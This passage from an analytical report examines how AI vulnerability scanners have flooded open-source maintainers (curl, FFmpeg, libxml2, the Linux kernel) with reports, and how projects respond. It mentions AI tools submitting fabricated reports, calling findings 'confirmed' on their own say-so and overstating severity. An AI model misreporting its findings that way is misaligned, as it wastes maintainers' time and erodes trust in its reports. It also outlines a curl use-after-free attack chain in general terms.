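The total number of reported findings also fell from October to November because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company discovered that many of its reports were duplicates of one another. Even a careful finder with every report in its own records had sent maintainers the same flaws more than once. Anthropic also says it considers how many reports a maintainer is already dealing with before it gets in touch, so the figure of 5,087 understates how much the company could send.

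The 12% is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. It is stronger evidence of a backlog, since more than 4,000 reports still had no known patch and thousands more confirmed findings were waiting behind them.

### FFmpeg, Google and the 90-day deadline

If fixing is the bottleneck, it matters who has to do it. The developers of FFmpeg, the media toolkit built into many browsers, apps and operating systems, argued with Google about this months before Kroah-Hartman's switch.

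Project Zero already gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In July 2025 it announced a trial policy under which it and Big Sleep would also publicly name the affected project within about a week of each report, and give the date the 90 days would end (Willis, 2025). They would still keep the technical details private.

On 8 August, Niedermayer (2025) told other FFmpeg developers in *fuzzer and security issues* that 17 vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, were still open, though several had fixes. He said new issues were arriving faster and now included fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep. The stream of security issues was, he said, one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late. Most of this backlog came from ordinary fuzzing, so FFmpeg was already short of people to fix flaws before AI agents added more.

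The argument became public that autumn, over a bug in the code that plays LucasArts' old Smush video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the bug affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. The bug was real, but FFmpeg's developers called the finding "CVE slop". They were angry that Google, a trillion-dollar company, had paid to find flaws in hobbyists' code and then left the hobbyists to fix them. PiunikaWeb's *Google vs FFmpeg* (2025) reported that they told security researchers to "just submit a patch". TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* reported that they also demanded funding.

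The Smush bug could still be a security risk. FFmpeg usually recognises a video's format from the file itself, so an attacker might be able to reach the Smush code by sending a file in that format to someone who has never heard of the 1995 game. Even so, a developer with ten open reports would be right to fix most other bugs first. A public deadline makes that harder because it gives this bug the same 90 days as a serious one.

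Willis wanted Google's policy to shorten the time between a fix in a library and its arrival in the products that contain the library, a goal that has little to do with FFmpeg in particular. Companies that use FFmpeg can't prepare for a fix if they don't know one is coming. He conceded that early notices might bring unwelcome attention to some developers, but considered this a small drawback. He also rejected the concern that notices would help attackers, who he said learn almost nothing from the bare fact that a flaw exists.

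Google Project Zero (2019) justifies its deadline by experience. It says its researchers let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Users were in danger during that time because attackers often find the same flaws independently. With deadlines, developers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported in time by July 2025. Project Zero also says its researchers often suggest a patch and are always available to help with one. This is consistent with FFmpeg's complaint, since "often" allows for reports without a patch and the statement describes Project Zero's researchers, not Big Sleep.

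Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended publishing vulnerabilities as a public good, according to TechSpot. The Smush bug is a fair example. A company that ships FFmpeg can leave out the decoder for a format its customers will never use, without any work from the volunteers, but it first has to know about the flaw.

Project Zero built its impressive record when good reports were scarce. The team had reported 2,131 flaws in about eleven years, fewer than 200 a year, and many went to large companies with paid security staff. Anthropic reported 5,087 in roughly one year. A deadline can make a company move staff from other work to security, but at a project where two people already spend all their spare time on reports, it can only change which flaw they fix next. Project Zero has noticed that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline.

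Project Zero's answer to the charge that deadlines endanger users also assumes that few flaws are published unfixed. It argues that publishing a handful hardly helps attackers, because turning one into a working attack takes a lot of skilled work. The argument would be weaker for a thousand unfixed flaws, especially now that models such as Mythos Preview can do much of that work for a few thousand dollars. Google has nevertheless kept the policy. *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the page where Project Zero lists new reports, still showed 90-day deadlines in November 2026.

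The patches FFmpeg asked for would help, but only partly. If every valid report in the invented example came with a good patch, fixing a flaw might take 5 hours instead of 20, mostly for review and release. The total would fall from 144 hours to 96, still nearly twice the original 50. If the reports also came with evidence good enough to cut the time to assess each one from 4 hours to 1, the total would drop to 36. A finder who wants to help therefore has to save the maintainer time on both assessing reports and fixing flaws.

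### libxml2 and the refusal to keep secrets

Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid volunteer who maintained libxml2, decided in May 2025 that he was no longer obliged to provide quick fixes. Apple, Google and Microsoft build libxml2, a library for reading XML, into their products. Wellnhofer was spending several hours a week on security reports. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) reported that the project had apparently received $11,000 in total donations, $10,000 of it from Google.

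The day before the announcement, a researcher at a security company had opened three security issues. One described a way to crash the library. In it, the researcher asked Wellnhofer for a CVE number, which he had no authority to assign, and for the date of a patch that the researcher hadn't written. Wellnhofer had fixed about a hundred similar bugs and didn't think they were critical.

He announced that libxml2 would treat vulnerabilities like any other bug. He would publish reports as soon as they arrived and fix the flaws when he had time. He called most of the secrecy around security "just theater" and hoped that openness would bring more help.

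Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to the GNOME desktop, worried that attackers would exploit flaws made public before anyone had fixed them. He agreed that wealthy companies should supply maintainers, and said that otherwise flaws would reach their deadlines unfixed. Wellnhofer was willing to train new maintainers but said there were no candidates. He thought the companies shouldn't have used libxml2 in browsers and operating systems, because it had never been good enough. Brockmeier found this a little unfair, since the project's website had advertised the library as capable and portable. But he agreed that the companies had done little to look after it since.

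Nobody in this dispute blamed AI. A small, routine flow of reports from human researchers was enough to overwhelm the maintenance of a library that an enormous number of people depend on. This supports the view that the shortage of people to fix flaws predates AI tools, and that the tools have made it much worse.

Wellnhofer resigned in September 2025. He had complained about security reports for months, but Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Maintainer Steps Down* reported that he gave no reason for leaving, so any link between the two is a guess. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reported that the project later added a notice saying it was unmaintained, had known security issues and was "foolish" to use on untrusted data. By then, nobody was left to act on another accurate report about libxml2.

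Open source licences generally offer code as is, with no promise of repairs, so a maintainer has no contractual duty to fix flaws for someone who downloads it for free. Brockmeier reports a proposal by Mike Hoye that projects should say so plainly in a standard file, on the principle that "access to code is no promise of access to people". Google didn't create the flaws it finds and had no contractual duty to look for them. But companies that earn money from products containing FFmpeg or libxml2 owe their customers safe software, and they can afford to write a patch. FFmpeg's developers have the stronger argument when the finder also uses the code, but their argument is weaker against an independent researcher who finds one flaw and reports it carefully.

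Most users of open source never pay for it, which economists call free riding. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an article in which six authors name free riding as a cause of thin funding. They also point out that after a component is fixed, the products built from it need new releases in sequence. A company that contributes a patch may therefore still wait a long time for a volunteer further along the chain.

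### Whether the flood will end by itself

Finding could outrun fixing only temporarily. Tarreau suspects that people are now reporting the kernel's bugs faster than developers write new ones, and hopes that the reports are clearing an old backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed, provided that developers also use AI to check new code before they accept it. In May, Torvalds similarly called AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*.

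Consider a hypothetical project that has 1,000 flaws current tools can find, and whose developers add 10 more each month. If searchers find a tenth of the remaining flaws every month and the maintainers fix them at once, the first month brings 100 reports. Monthly reports fall to about 35 after a year and about 17 after two years, then slowly approach 10, the rate at which new flaws appear.

This can only happen if maintainers fix the flaws immediately. If a flaw stays in the code, the next searcher can find it and file a duplicate report. A stronger model can also find flaws that earlier models missed, which restarts the process with a higher number of flaws. Developers are writing more code, too. Torvalds estimated that the last two kernel releases had about 20% more commits than usual, which would mean about 20% more new bugs if developers make mistakes at the same rate.

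A first sign of relief had come by November from BPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on it, had told Torvalds that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The same week, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes said he would stop reviewing changes outside the areas he maintains, because AI-generated patches had grown to about half of what he saw in review.

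The kernel also has an advantage that few open source projects share, because companies employ most of its developers. Commercial software makers can increase their output even faster. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June and a record 974 in September. A library with two volunteers has no paid developers to call on. Its old flaws may be just as finite as the kernel's, but reports would stop piling up only when searchers ran out of flaws to find or the volunteers had more time to fix them.

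## Are the AI findings real vulnerabilities?

A backlog of a thousand reports could contain a thousand dangerous flaws or almost none. People who blame the overload on fabricated reports expect almost none, while the companies behind the tools report thousands of vulnerabilities. Both can cite accurate figures because the term "valid" covers everything from a harmless defect to a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server.

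### Four outcomes

A finding is fabricated if the flaw it describes does not exist. One example is the HTTP/3 report that had Stenberg looking for an invented function.

A finding can also describe a real defect that no attacker could exploit, which curl's developers call "just a bug". In June 2026, the security company AISLE (2026) described an error in libcurl, the part of curl that other programs include. When a program copied a transfer that used stream dependencies, a rarely used HTTP/2 feature, libcurl could keep using memory after freeing it. This kind of error, called a use-after-free, is often dangerous, but this one did not get a CVE.

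Some findings are real but minor vulnerabilities. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) describes another use-after-free that AISLE found in the same feature. It happens only if a program sets up stream dependencies, resets the transfer and then closes it. curl's developers rated the flaw Low, gave it a CVE and fixed it by removing the feature. The two errors are so similar that another team might well have treated them the same way.

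The remaining findings are serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's published list includes a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator rights.

### What the 94.2% measures

By 2 November 2026, the outside firms that check Claude's findings for Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed, a true positive rate of 94.2%. For each finding, a firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Few fabrications would pass these checks, so the figure is good evidence that Claude seldom invents the flaws that reach the firms.

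It is much weaker evidence that maintainers would consider the flaws vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because the project doesn't try to protect against that kind of flaw. The firms judge the findings before the maintainers see the reports, and Anthropic admits that a firm can be wrong.

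The rate also covers only about one in six of Claude's candidates. Anthropic and the firms prioritized critical and high-severity findings for review, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, doubted the figure in late summer, when it stood at 91.4%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 247 findings in Anthropic's public ledger that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, and 202 that maintainers had fixed. These counts are weak evidence about accuracy, because fixes take months and Anthropic also withdraws findings that duplicate a known flaw, which are still true positives by its definition.

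Maintainers ask a harder question than the firms do, which is whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Suppose Claude finds that Calread crashes when a mail program passes it no file. A firm could reproduce the crash in a minute and mark the finding as real. But Calread's manual tells programmers to check for this, and a stranger can't cause the crash by sending a calendar file, so Ines would call it at most a bug, not a vulnerability.

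A tool's true positive rate can be much higher than its confirmation rate. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl an automated e-mail reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, wrote that 41 of the 45 pointed to real problems, but that his team considered only five to be vulnerabilities. This batch would have a true positive rate of 91% under Anthropic's definition, but its confirmation rate was 11%.

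### The AI scans of curl

Several companies have searched curl with AI, and curl's developers have published many of their verdicts. AISLE supplied the totals for its own scans.

| Scan | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, autumn 2025 | 29, counting only valid ones | 5 | 24 other valid findings |
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 just a bug, 3 false positives |
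| Trail of Bits and OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 by 12 June | Bugs, unclear documentation, a few false positives |
| AISLE, in curl 8.21.0, June 2026 | No total given | 6 of the release's 18 | Several bugs, at least 3 of them memory errors |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 | 22 bugs, 1 false positive |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 just bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 wrong |

The Mythos report described its five findings as "confirmed", but only the model had confirmed them. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that he and his colleagues needed several hours to narrow the five to one vulnerability. The three false positives were real shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, almost all of them correctly. Mythos was better at finding defects than at identifying which ones endangered users.

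An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits did the June review, spending a week on curl's code in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models.

The three scans with complete counts (Mythos, August and November) produced 79 findings, of which 71 (90%) were real defects and 12 (15%) were vulnerabilities, all rated Low severity. The 15% matches curl's confirmation rate for most of its bounty, but most reports then did not identify a bug at all. The main improvement, which the confirmation rate does not measure, is that nearly all the findings from these scans identify a defect worth knowing about.

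This isn't true of every report sent to curl. Stenberg said that earlier in 2026 an average of about 43% of reports were "just a bug". If another 16% or so were vulnerabilities, as in the spring, about four reports in ten were neither. Some of those must date from the last weeks of the AI slop, and others were probably duplicates or described documented behaviour.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. AISLE's count for autumn 2025 leaves out any findings that curl rejected, and nobody can calculate a rate without a total for June. Stenberg's figure for the Trail of Bits review was early and may have risen since. In autumn 2026 curl also tightened its criteria for a Low-severity vulnerability, so some of November's 36 bugs might have received a CVE if they had been reported in May.

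The later scans also had fewer bugs left to find. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, the AI tools AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and Stenberg thought a dozen or more of their findings had become CVEs.

A company can also change its confirmation rate by sorting its findings before it sends them. In September AISLE gave curl a list of 160 issues, many with patches, and said they weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026* agreed that most were genuine bugs, and his team worked through them without urgency. These 160 don't lower AISLE's confirmation rate. Had AISLE called them all vulnerabilities, as Anthropic did with its 45, its rate would have been far lower for the same flaws.

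AISLE has found more curl vulnerabilities than anyone else, with 35 CVEs in about a year. According to AISLE, 18 of the 35 came out with the October release. Stenberg (2026) praised AISLE's detailed and accurate findings and the skilled people behind them in *A curl audit by Aisle*.

Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents the August scan as a victory over the big laboratories. Stenberg had posted on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. A day later he had 29 reports from AISLE. This is good evidence that code can still have flaws when one tool finds none, but weaker evidence that AISLE, which sells its tool, has the better one, because curl had already fixed what the others found. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported a worse flaw in curl than any of AISLE's.

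### CVE-2026-92392

curl's disclosure policy describes a Low vulnerability as one that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger". Most of the AI findings that curl confirms are at this level. Of the 18 vulnerabilities in the June release, four were Medium and the others Low, as the project's *Release presentation* shows. Curl had published only two High ones since 2021.

On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported a curl vulnerability that deserved the higher rating. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, which curl's developers had not yet signed up for. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, explained that they signed up the next month because of this find.

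The flaw is a use-after-free in curl's HTTP/2 upload code. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains how an attack would work. A program that uses libcurl keeps a record, called a handle, for each transfer. The victim starts an upload to a hostile server. The server signals curl to pause, sends part of an answer and then cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open. Curl ends the transfer but does not delete one pointer to its handle. The program then frees the handle, as it should.

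During the final clean-up, curl sets aside memory for incoming data, and that memory can be where the handle used to be. The server's data then overwrites what was there, including the address of a function that curl is about to call, so the server can make curl run the attacker's code. Operating systems randomize the layout of memory to prevent this kind of attack, but curl also sends the server a request that reveals some of the addresses.

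The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) reported that the demonstration worked under strict conditions. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server with a valid certificate. The attacker needs memory laid out in a pattern that varies between Linux versions and programs, and has room for only about 23 bytes. Stenberg thinks most attempts would crash the program, so his team rated the flaw High instead of Critical.

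Curl's security team confirmed the report within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. The report included a complete environment where the team could watch the attack succeed, and Stenberg called it awesome. He could only presume that Anthropic's models had helped find the flaw, so Tong's own share of the work is unclear.

By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. Only one was rated High, a poor yield for a year of searching by so many people, but curl has so many installations that a single flaw that lets a server run code could do more harm than all the Low ones combined. Average severity is therefore a poor measure of whether the search was worthwhile. It is a better indication of how much work the search created for maintainers, who had to assess all the other flaws too.

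Only 14 of the 81 were memory mistakes that a safer programming language would probably have prevented. Most of the others presumably cause no crash, so curl's developers have to judge whether an attacker could gain anything from them. Those judgments leave more room for disagreement than a memory checker's output does.

### Serious flaws in other projects

Curl is a poor guide to how severe AI findings are elsewhere, because it has had years of fuzzing and several paid audits. The Mythos report noted that finding a flaw in curl's most heavily used parts was unlikely. Stenberg expects that a project that has never used the new tools would find a huge number of flaws with them.

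AISLE's own tally supports him. By early September it listed 381 CVEs in 105 projects, 186 of them high or critical. None of AISLE's 17 curl CVEs at that point was high or critical. In FFmpeg, AISLE reported six high or critical flaws in August alone, including one that had been in the code for 19 years.

Anthropic's list includes two more vulnerabilities that a maintainer could recognize as urgent without a numerical score. A flaw in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters, let a visitor without an account read anything in the database. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity.

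Severity scores can mislead. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) lists the slight flaw in stream dependencies at 9.8 out of 10, or "critical", although curl's developers had rated it Low and later versions no longer have the feature. The developers reject the scoring system behind that number because they think it often doesn't reflect all the factors involved. They are clearly right in this case, since hardly any program does what their advisory describes as necessary to trigger the flaw. AISLE's 186 high and critical flaws may include some with similarly inflated scores.

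Claude rates the severity of its findings first, then one of the outside firms does, and sometimes the maintainer does too. Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Most of their disagreements were about findings that Claude had rated critical. The firms kept only 170 of those 302 ratings and lowered most of the others to high. Claude and the firms still each rated about three quarters of all the findings as high or critical.

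Maintainers rate the findings as much less severe than Claude does. Garrity compared the findings that both had rated by late summer and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to maintainers applying their own rules, which Claude doesn't have access to when it rates a flaw. Some maintainers may also underrate flaws in their own code, but they usually know best how people use it.

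Even 51.3% is far higher than curl's one in 81. Maintainers themselves have accepted many AI findings as serious, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tools mostly produce noise. The figure doesn't mean that half of all AI findings are serious, because Anthropic reports the worst ones first and many findings have no rating from a maintainer.

### What the models still get wrong

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received practically no slop since the spring, though many people were still telling him in October 2026 to ignore it. In the last few months curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all made with some help from AI. They were typically accurate, though far too long. Most now came with a good reproducer, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work.

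He still found the models bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, and added that human reporters are bad at this too. In the November batch, the problem was mostly deciding which bugs counted as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings Low, so it had hardly exaggerated their severity, but curl judged 36 of the 45 too minor to count as vulnerabilities at all. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

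The models also produce what Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls "crazy combos". Libcurl has more than 300 options, and a model can keep trying sequences of them until something unexpected happens. curl's *HTTP/2 server push UAF* (2026) describes a confirmed vulnerability that requires five conditions. The program must use HTTP/2, share connections between transfers and turn on server push, which lets a server send files that nobody has asked for. The server must then push something, and the program must accept it.

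Stenberg argues that fixing many such findings protects nobody, because either no real program uses the combination of options, or the fault appears every time and the program's developer notices it immediately. Most libcurl users never tell the project how they use it, which weakens this argument because nobody can be sure that a combination is unused. Even so, an attacker usually can't choose a program's options, and can't exploit the fault unless a program already uses that combination.

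Stenberg would like to dismiss all Low vulnerabilities, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else will. He can refuse only those that don't affect real users, and he intends to do so more often. Curl's confirmation rate may therefore fall in the coming months even if the tools improve. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, mentioned another 25 findings that OSS Scanner had rated Low and that his team had put off until after its next release.

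### What would settle the question

Nearly all the evidence comes either from findings that a company selected or from curl, which is unusually well tested. A fair test would scan randomly chosen projects with several tools and take a random sample of the findings before anyone had sorted them. The projects' maintainers would then assign each finding to one of the four outcomes. They would record duplicates separately, because a duplicate can describe a serious flaw and still be useless to them.

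The sample would have to be fairly large. With five of 45 findings confirmed, the long-run rate could plausibly be between 5% and 24%. With 400 findings and a rate near 15%, the margin of error would shrink to three or four percentage points either way, or somewhat more because findings from the same project tend to be alike. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, judging 400 findings would take 800 to 3,200 hours, so somebody would have to pay the maintainers for the work.

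Anthropic's ledger, which has 7,349 entries, could supply part of the sample. The company publishes a digital fingerprint for each entry before it reveals the details, so outsiders can check that it hasn't altered the finding since. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which leaves out most of Claude's candidates. The maintainers would also need a shared definition of a vulnerability, or the results would partly measure how strict each project is.

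## Do ending bounties and limiting intake reduce the load?

Someone has to open every report to find out whether it describes a serious flaw, so several projects have tried to reduce the number they receive. Ending payments for reports should work if people send them for the money, but should do little if they send them because a cheap tool produced a finding. Projects can also restrict who may send reports, when and where, whatever the sender's motive. Curl has tried both approaches since January 2026 and has published most of the numbers.

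### Curl after the bounty

In August 2025, curl planned to leave HackerOne first and end its bounty later if leaving didn't help enough. Instead, it did both on 1 February 2026, moving to GitHub's private reporting form and ending all rewards, which makes the effects of the two changes harder to separate.

On 4 February Stenberg posted that early data indicated "turning off the bug-bounty may not make much difference", as Brockmeier reported. Eight days later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that the number of reports had gone down, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. By 25 February the flood of reports had "dried out substantially", according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. He didn't know whether this was because the bounty had ended or because curl had moved to GitHub, and thought some senders might not have found the new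 address yet.

The same post announced that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. GitHub's form sent whole reports by e-mail, which could leak them, and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports. It also had no labels for marking reports as slop, so the team couldn't easily keep statistics on what it received.

Curl received eight reports during its weeks on GitHub, one of them a real vulnerability. New reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, wrote Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. This suggests that the change of platform contributed a lot to February's lull. By mid-April, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

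| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3.5 |
| 1–16 January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | about 9 |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | about 2 |
| Mid-April 2026 | No | HackerOne | about 8 |
| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 |

Curl was therefore getting reports in April at more than twice the 2025 rate, and at nearly the rate of early January, when it still paid bounties. The reports had also improved. The confirmation rate was back at 15% or 16%, and Stenberg noted that many more of the remaining reports described real bugs. His remark of 4 February turned out to be right about the volume, but that doesn't show the money had never mattered.

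### Why better tools hide the effect of the money

The AI tools improved during the same weeks. When a reader asked what curl had done to raise the quality of its reports, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". On 13 March he had written in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) that the AI analysers used on curl seemed to have reported most of what they could find, but a month later he was describing an avalanche of reports.

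If ending the bounty halved the number of reports and better tools doubled it, curl would have received about as many reports in April as in January. The same would be true if neither change had any effect, so we can't distinguish these cases by comparing curl's reports before and after.

Projects that offered no bounty in either year give a rough idea of how much the tools alone increased reports. Reports to Python's security team came in more than eight times as fast in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. Tarreau's figures imply that reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose by a factor of three and a half to seven. Curl's intake only doubled, so if it would otherwise have grown like the other two, ending the bounty prevented most of the increase.

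This comparison is interesting but shaky. Curl's flood had started in 2025, so its reports were growing from a much higher level than Python's. Python was also steering people from e-mail to the GitHub form that supplied its count. The FOSDEM questioner's project had never paid bounties and still saw a 600% rise. Like the Python and kernel examples, this shows that a project can be flooded without a bounty, though a bounty might make the flood worse.

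By mid-March, nobody who reported a flaw to curl had complained about the missing reward or even mentioned it. This doesn't show whether ending the bounty reduced the load, because these reporters may never have cared about the money, or people who did may have gone elsewhere.

Someone who reports a bug can also profit without a bounty. In the comments under Brockmeier's article, one reader expected the surge to slow once people had to pay the full price of AI. Another replied that for a mediocre computer science student who wants a well-paid job, a record of open source contributions is worth far more than the AI costs.

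The price of AI tools could affect the number of reports more than bounties do. In late April curl went several days without a report, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, wondered whether there was some merit in the jokes that AI had become too expensive. A few quiet days don't prove that, but a lasting price rise, unlike a change in bounties, would affect projects whether or not they pay for reports.

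### How to separate money from tools

Even if AI tools stayed the same, curl's numbers alone would be hard to interpret because weekly counts fluctuate. If reports arrived independently at an average of eight a week, a project would need about six weeks of data before a policy change and six after to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to four, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a drop to six would take about 27 weeks on each side, or about a year in total, and AI tools can't be expected to stay the same for that long. Reports also arrive in clusters, like the 18 that curl got in one day in May, so a project would need even more data than these estimates suggest.

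A better test may come from the Internet Bug Bounty, the outside fund that used to cover curl's rewards. It had paused its payouts by April 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* thought the rising number of decent reports had contributed to that. He added that curl had been only slightly ahead of the fund. The pause removed rewards at the same time from every project that relied on the fund, regardless of the reports each was receiving. Researchers could compare those projects with similar ones that kept paying from their own money and with others that never paid. Better tools should affect all three groups, so a drop in reports found only in the first group would probably be due to the loss of rewards.

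The comparison would need weekly counts from before and after the pause, sorted into fabricated reports, ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities, because bounty payments may well attract fabricated reports and have no effect on accurate ones. It would also have to exclude projects that changed platform in the same months, as curl did.

HackerOne could learn more about the effect of bounties than any single project, since it can follow an account from one programme to another. If the people who used to report to curl moved to programmes that still pay, the reward was influencing where they reported. The company could also double the rewards at randomly chosen projects for three months, with their consent, though this might give their maintainers more reports to handle.

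### A month without reports

In June 2026 curl announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, presented the pause as a rest after about four months of huge pressure. The team would close its HackerOne form and would not act on e-mails. The public trackers for ordinary bugs and code changes stayed open, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. The team also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog.

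Stenberg wrote that the team would read about any emergency in August, or earlier if the person raising it bought a support contract.

The maintainers felt the difference within days. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers reviewed code changes that had been waiting for months, worked on neglected parts of curl and filled gaps in the documentation. Some travelled, while others kept answering messages but enjoyed doing it without the pressure. Stenberg ignored a vulnerability report that one person sent to his private address.

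The pause conflicted with the rules of the CVE system. Curl is one of the organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and these organisations must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. When somebody reminded the team of this before the holiday, Stenberg (2026) replied that curl could ignore the rule because the body above it in the system could assign a number in an emergency. No emergency came, so this arrangement was not tested.

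He also noticed that no company bought a support contract to stay covered in July, and concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may have been right not to worry, but it is just as likely that many didn't know about the pause, or didn't know that their products contained curl.

Only seven reports arrived in the week after intake reopened in August, the first within 30 minutes, and one was a confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* and the e-mail that followed it. A week later, reports were still infrequent. One of the new ones was slop of the older kind, and its sender was banned. Everyone had expected a backlog; at seven reports a week, the closure of nearly five weeks would have held back about 33.

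Some senders of the 33 reports probably lost interest or turned to another project, but that doesn't mean most of the reports were never worth sending. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, which took no break and saw no real slowdown in July, so people hadn't stopped searching.

Curl's releases suggest that the pause only delayed some of the work. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. The September release, whose cycle included the pause, came with ten CVEs, and the October release, only six weeks later, fixed 22. But most of those 22 came from AISLE's audit, which might have found them in the autumn even without the pause.

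The risk to users is harder to judge. When the pause ended, Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from it, though he said he would be surprised if they had. The serious upload flaw that Anthropic reported on 15 September took curl 29 days to fix and release. If the same report had come on 1 July, users would have waited about a month longer. A pause works well as a holiday, and several other projects copied it, but it reduces the load only while it lasts. Each new pause also carries a small risk that someone will find a serious flaw that month.

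### Minor flaws in public

By October, curl's maintainers felt close to their limit again. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of Low or Medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only High and Critical reports stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who aren't sure of the severity can start on HackerOne, and the team will assess it. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below High, so the rule makes nearly all reports public.

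Stenberg acknowledged that this was a survival measure and that a public report takes as much work as a private one, but he hoped more people would share the work. At Calread, only Ines and her colleague can look at a private report, but any programmer can test a public one, object to its severity or improve the fix. Linux distributors also see fixes earlier.

Another of his reasons is that whenever curl publishes a batch of CVEs, an "army of AI-using researchers" feeds the fixes to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby. If they do this while the fix is still under discussion, curl can correct those mistakes in the same release instead of getting a new round of reports after it.

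In a later post, *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains the labels that show where each report stands:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| vuln:ASSESS | A possible vulnerability that nobody has judged yet |
| vuln:NONE | Just a bug, or a risk too small to count as Low |
| vuln:LOW | A confirmed vulnerability of Low severity |
| vuln:MEDIUM | A confirmed vulnerability of Medium severity |

Every report that might concern security starts with the first label, and a maintainer replaces it after the assessment. Anyone with a convincing argument can get a verdict reopened. The team merges the fix as soon as it works. It also prepares the CVE entry and the advisory in public, but sends them to the CVE database only when the release with the fix comes out. Until then, anyone who reads curl's repository can see the flaw, but the security scanners that most companies rely on don't flag it.

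That gap is the main danger, as acknowledged in the announcement, because it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each minor flaw against curl's users. Under curl's policy, the fix for a serious flaw stays private until at most 48 hours before the release, but the fix for a minor one can be public for weeks. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, a model sometimes turned a published fix into an exploit in under an hour.

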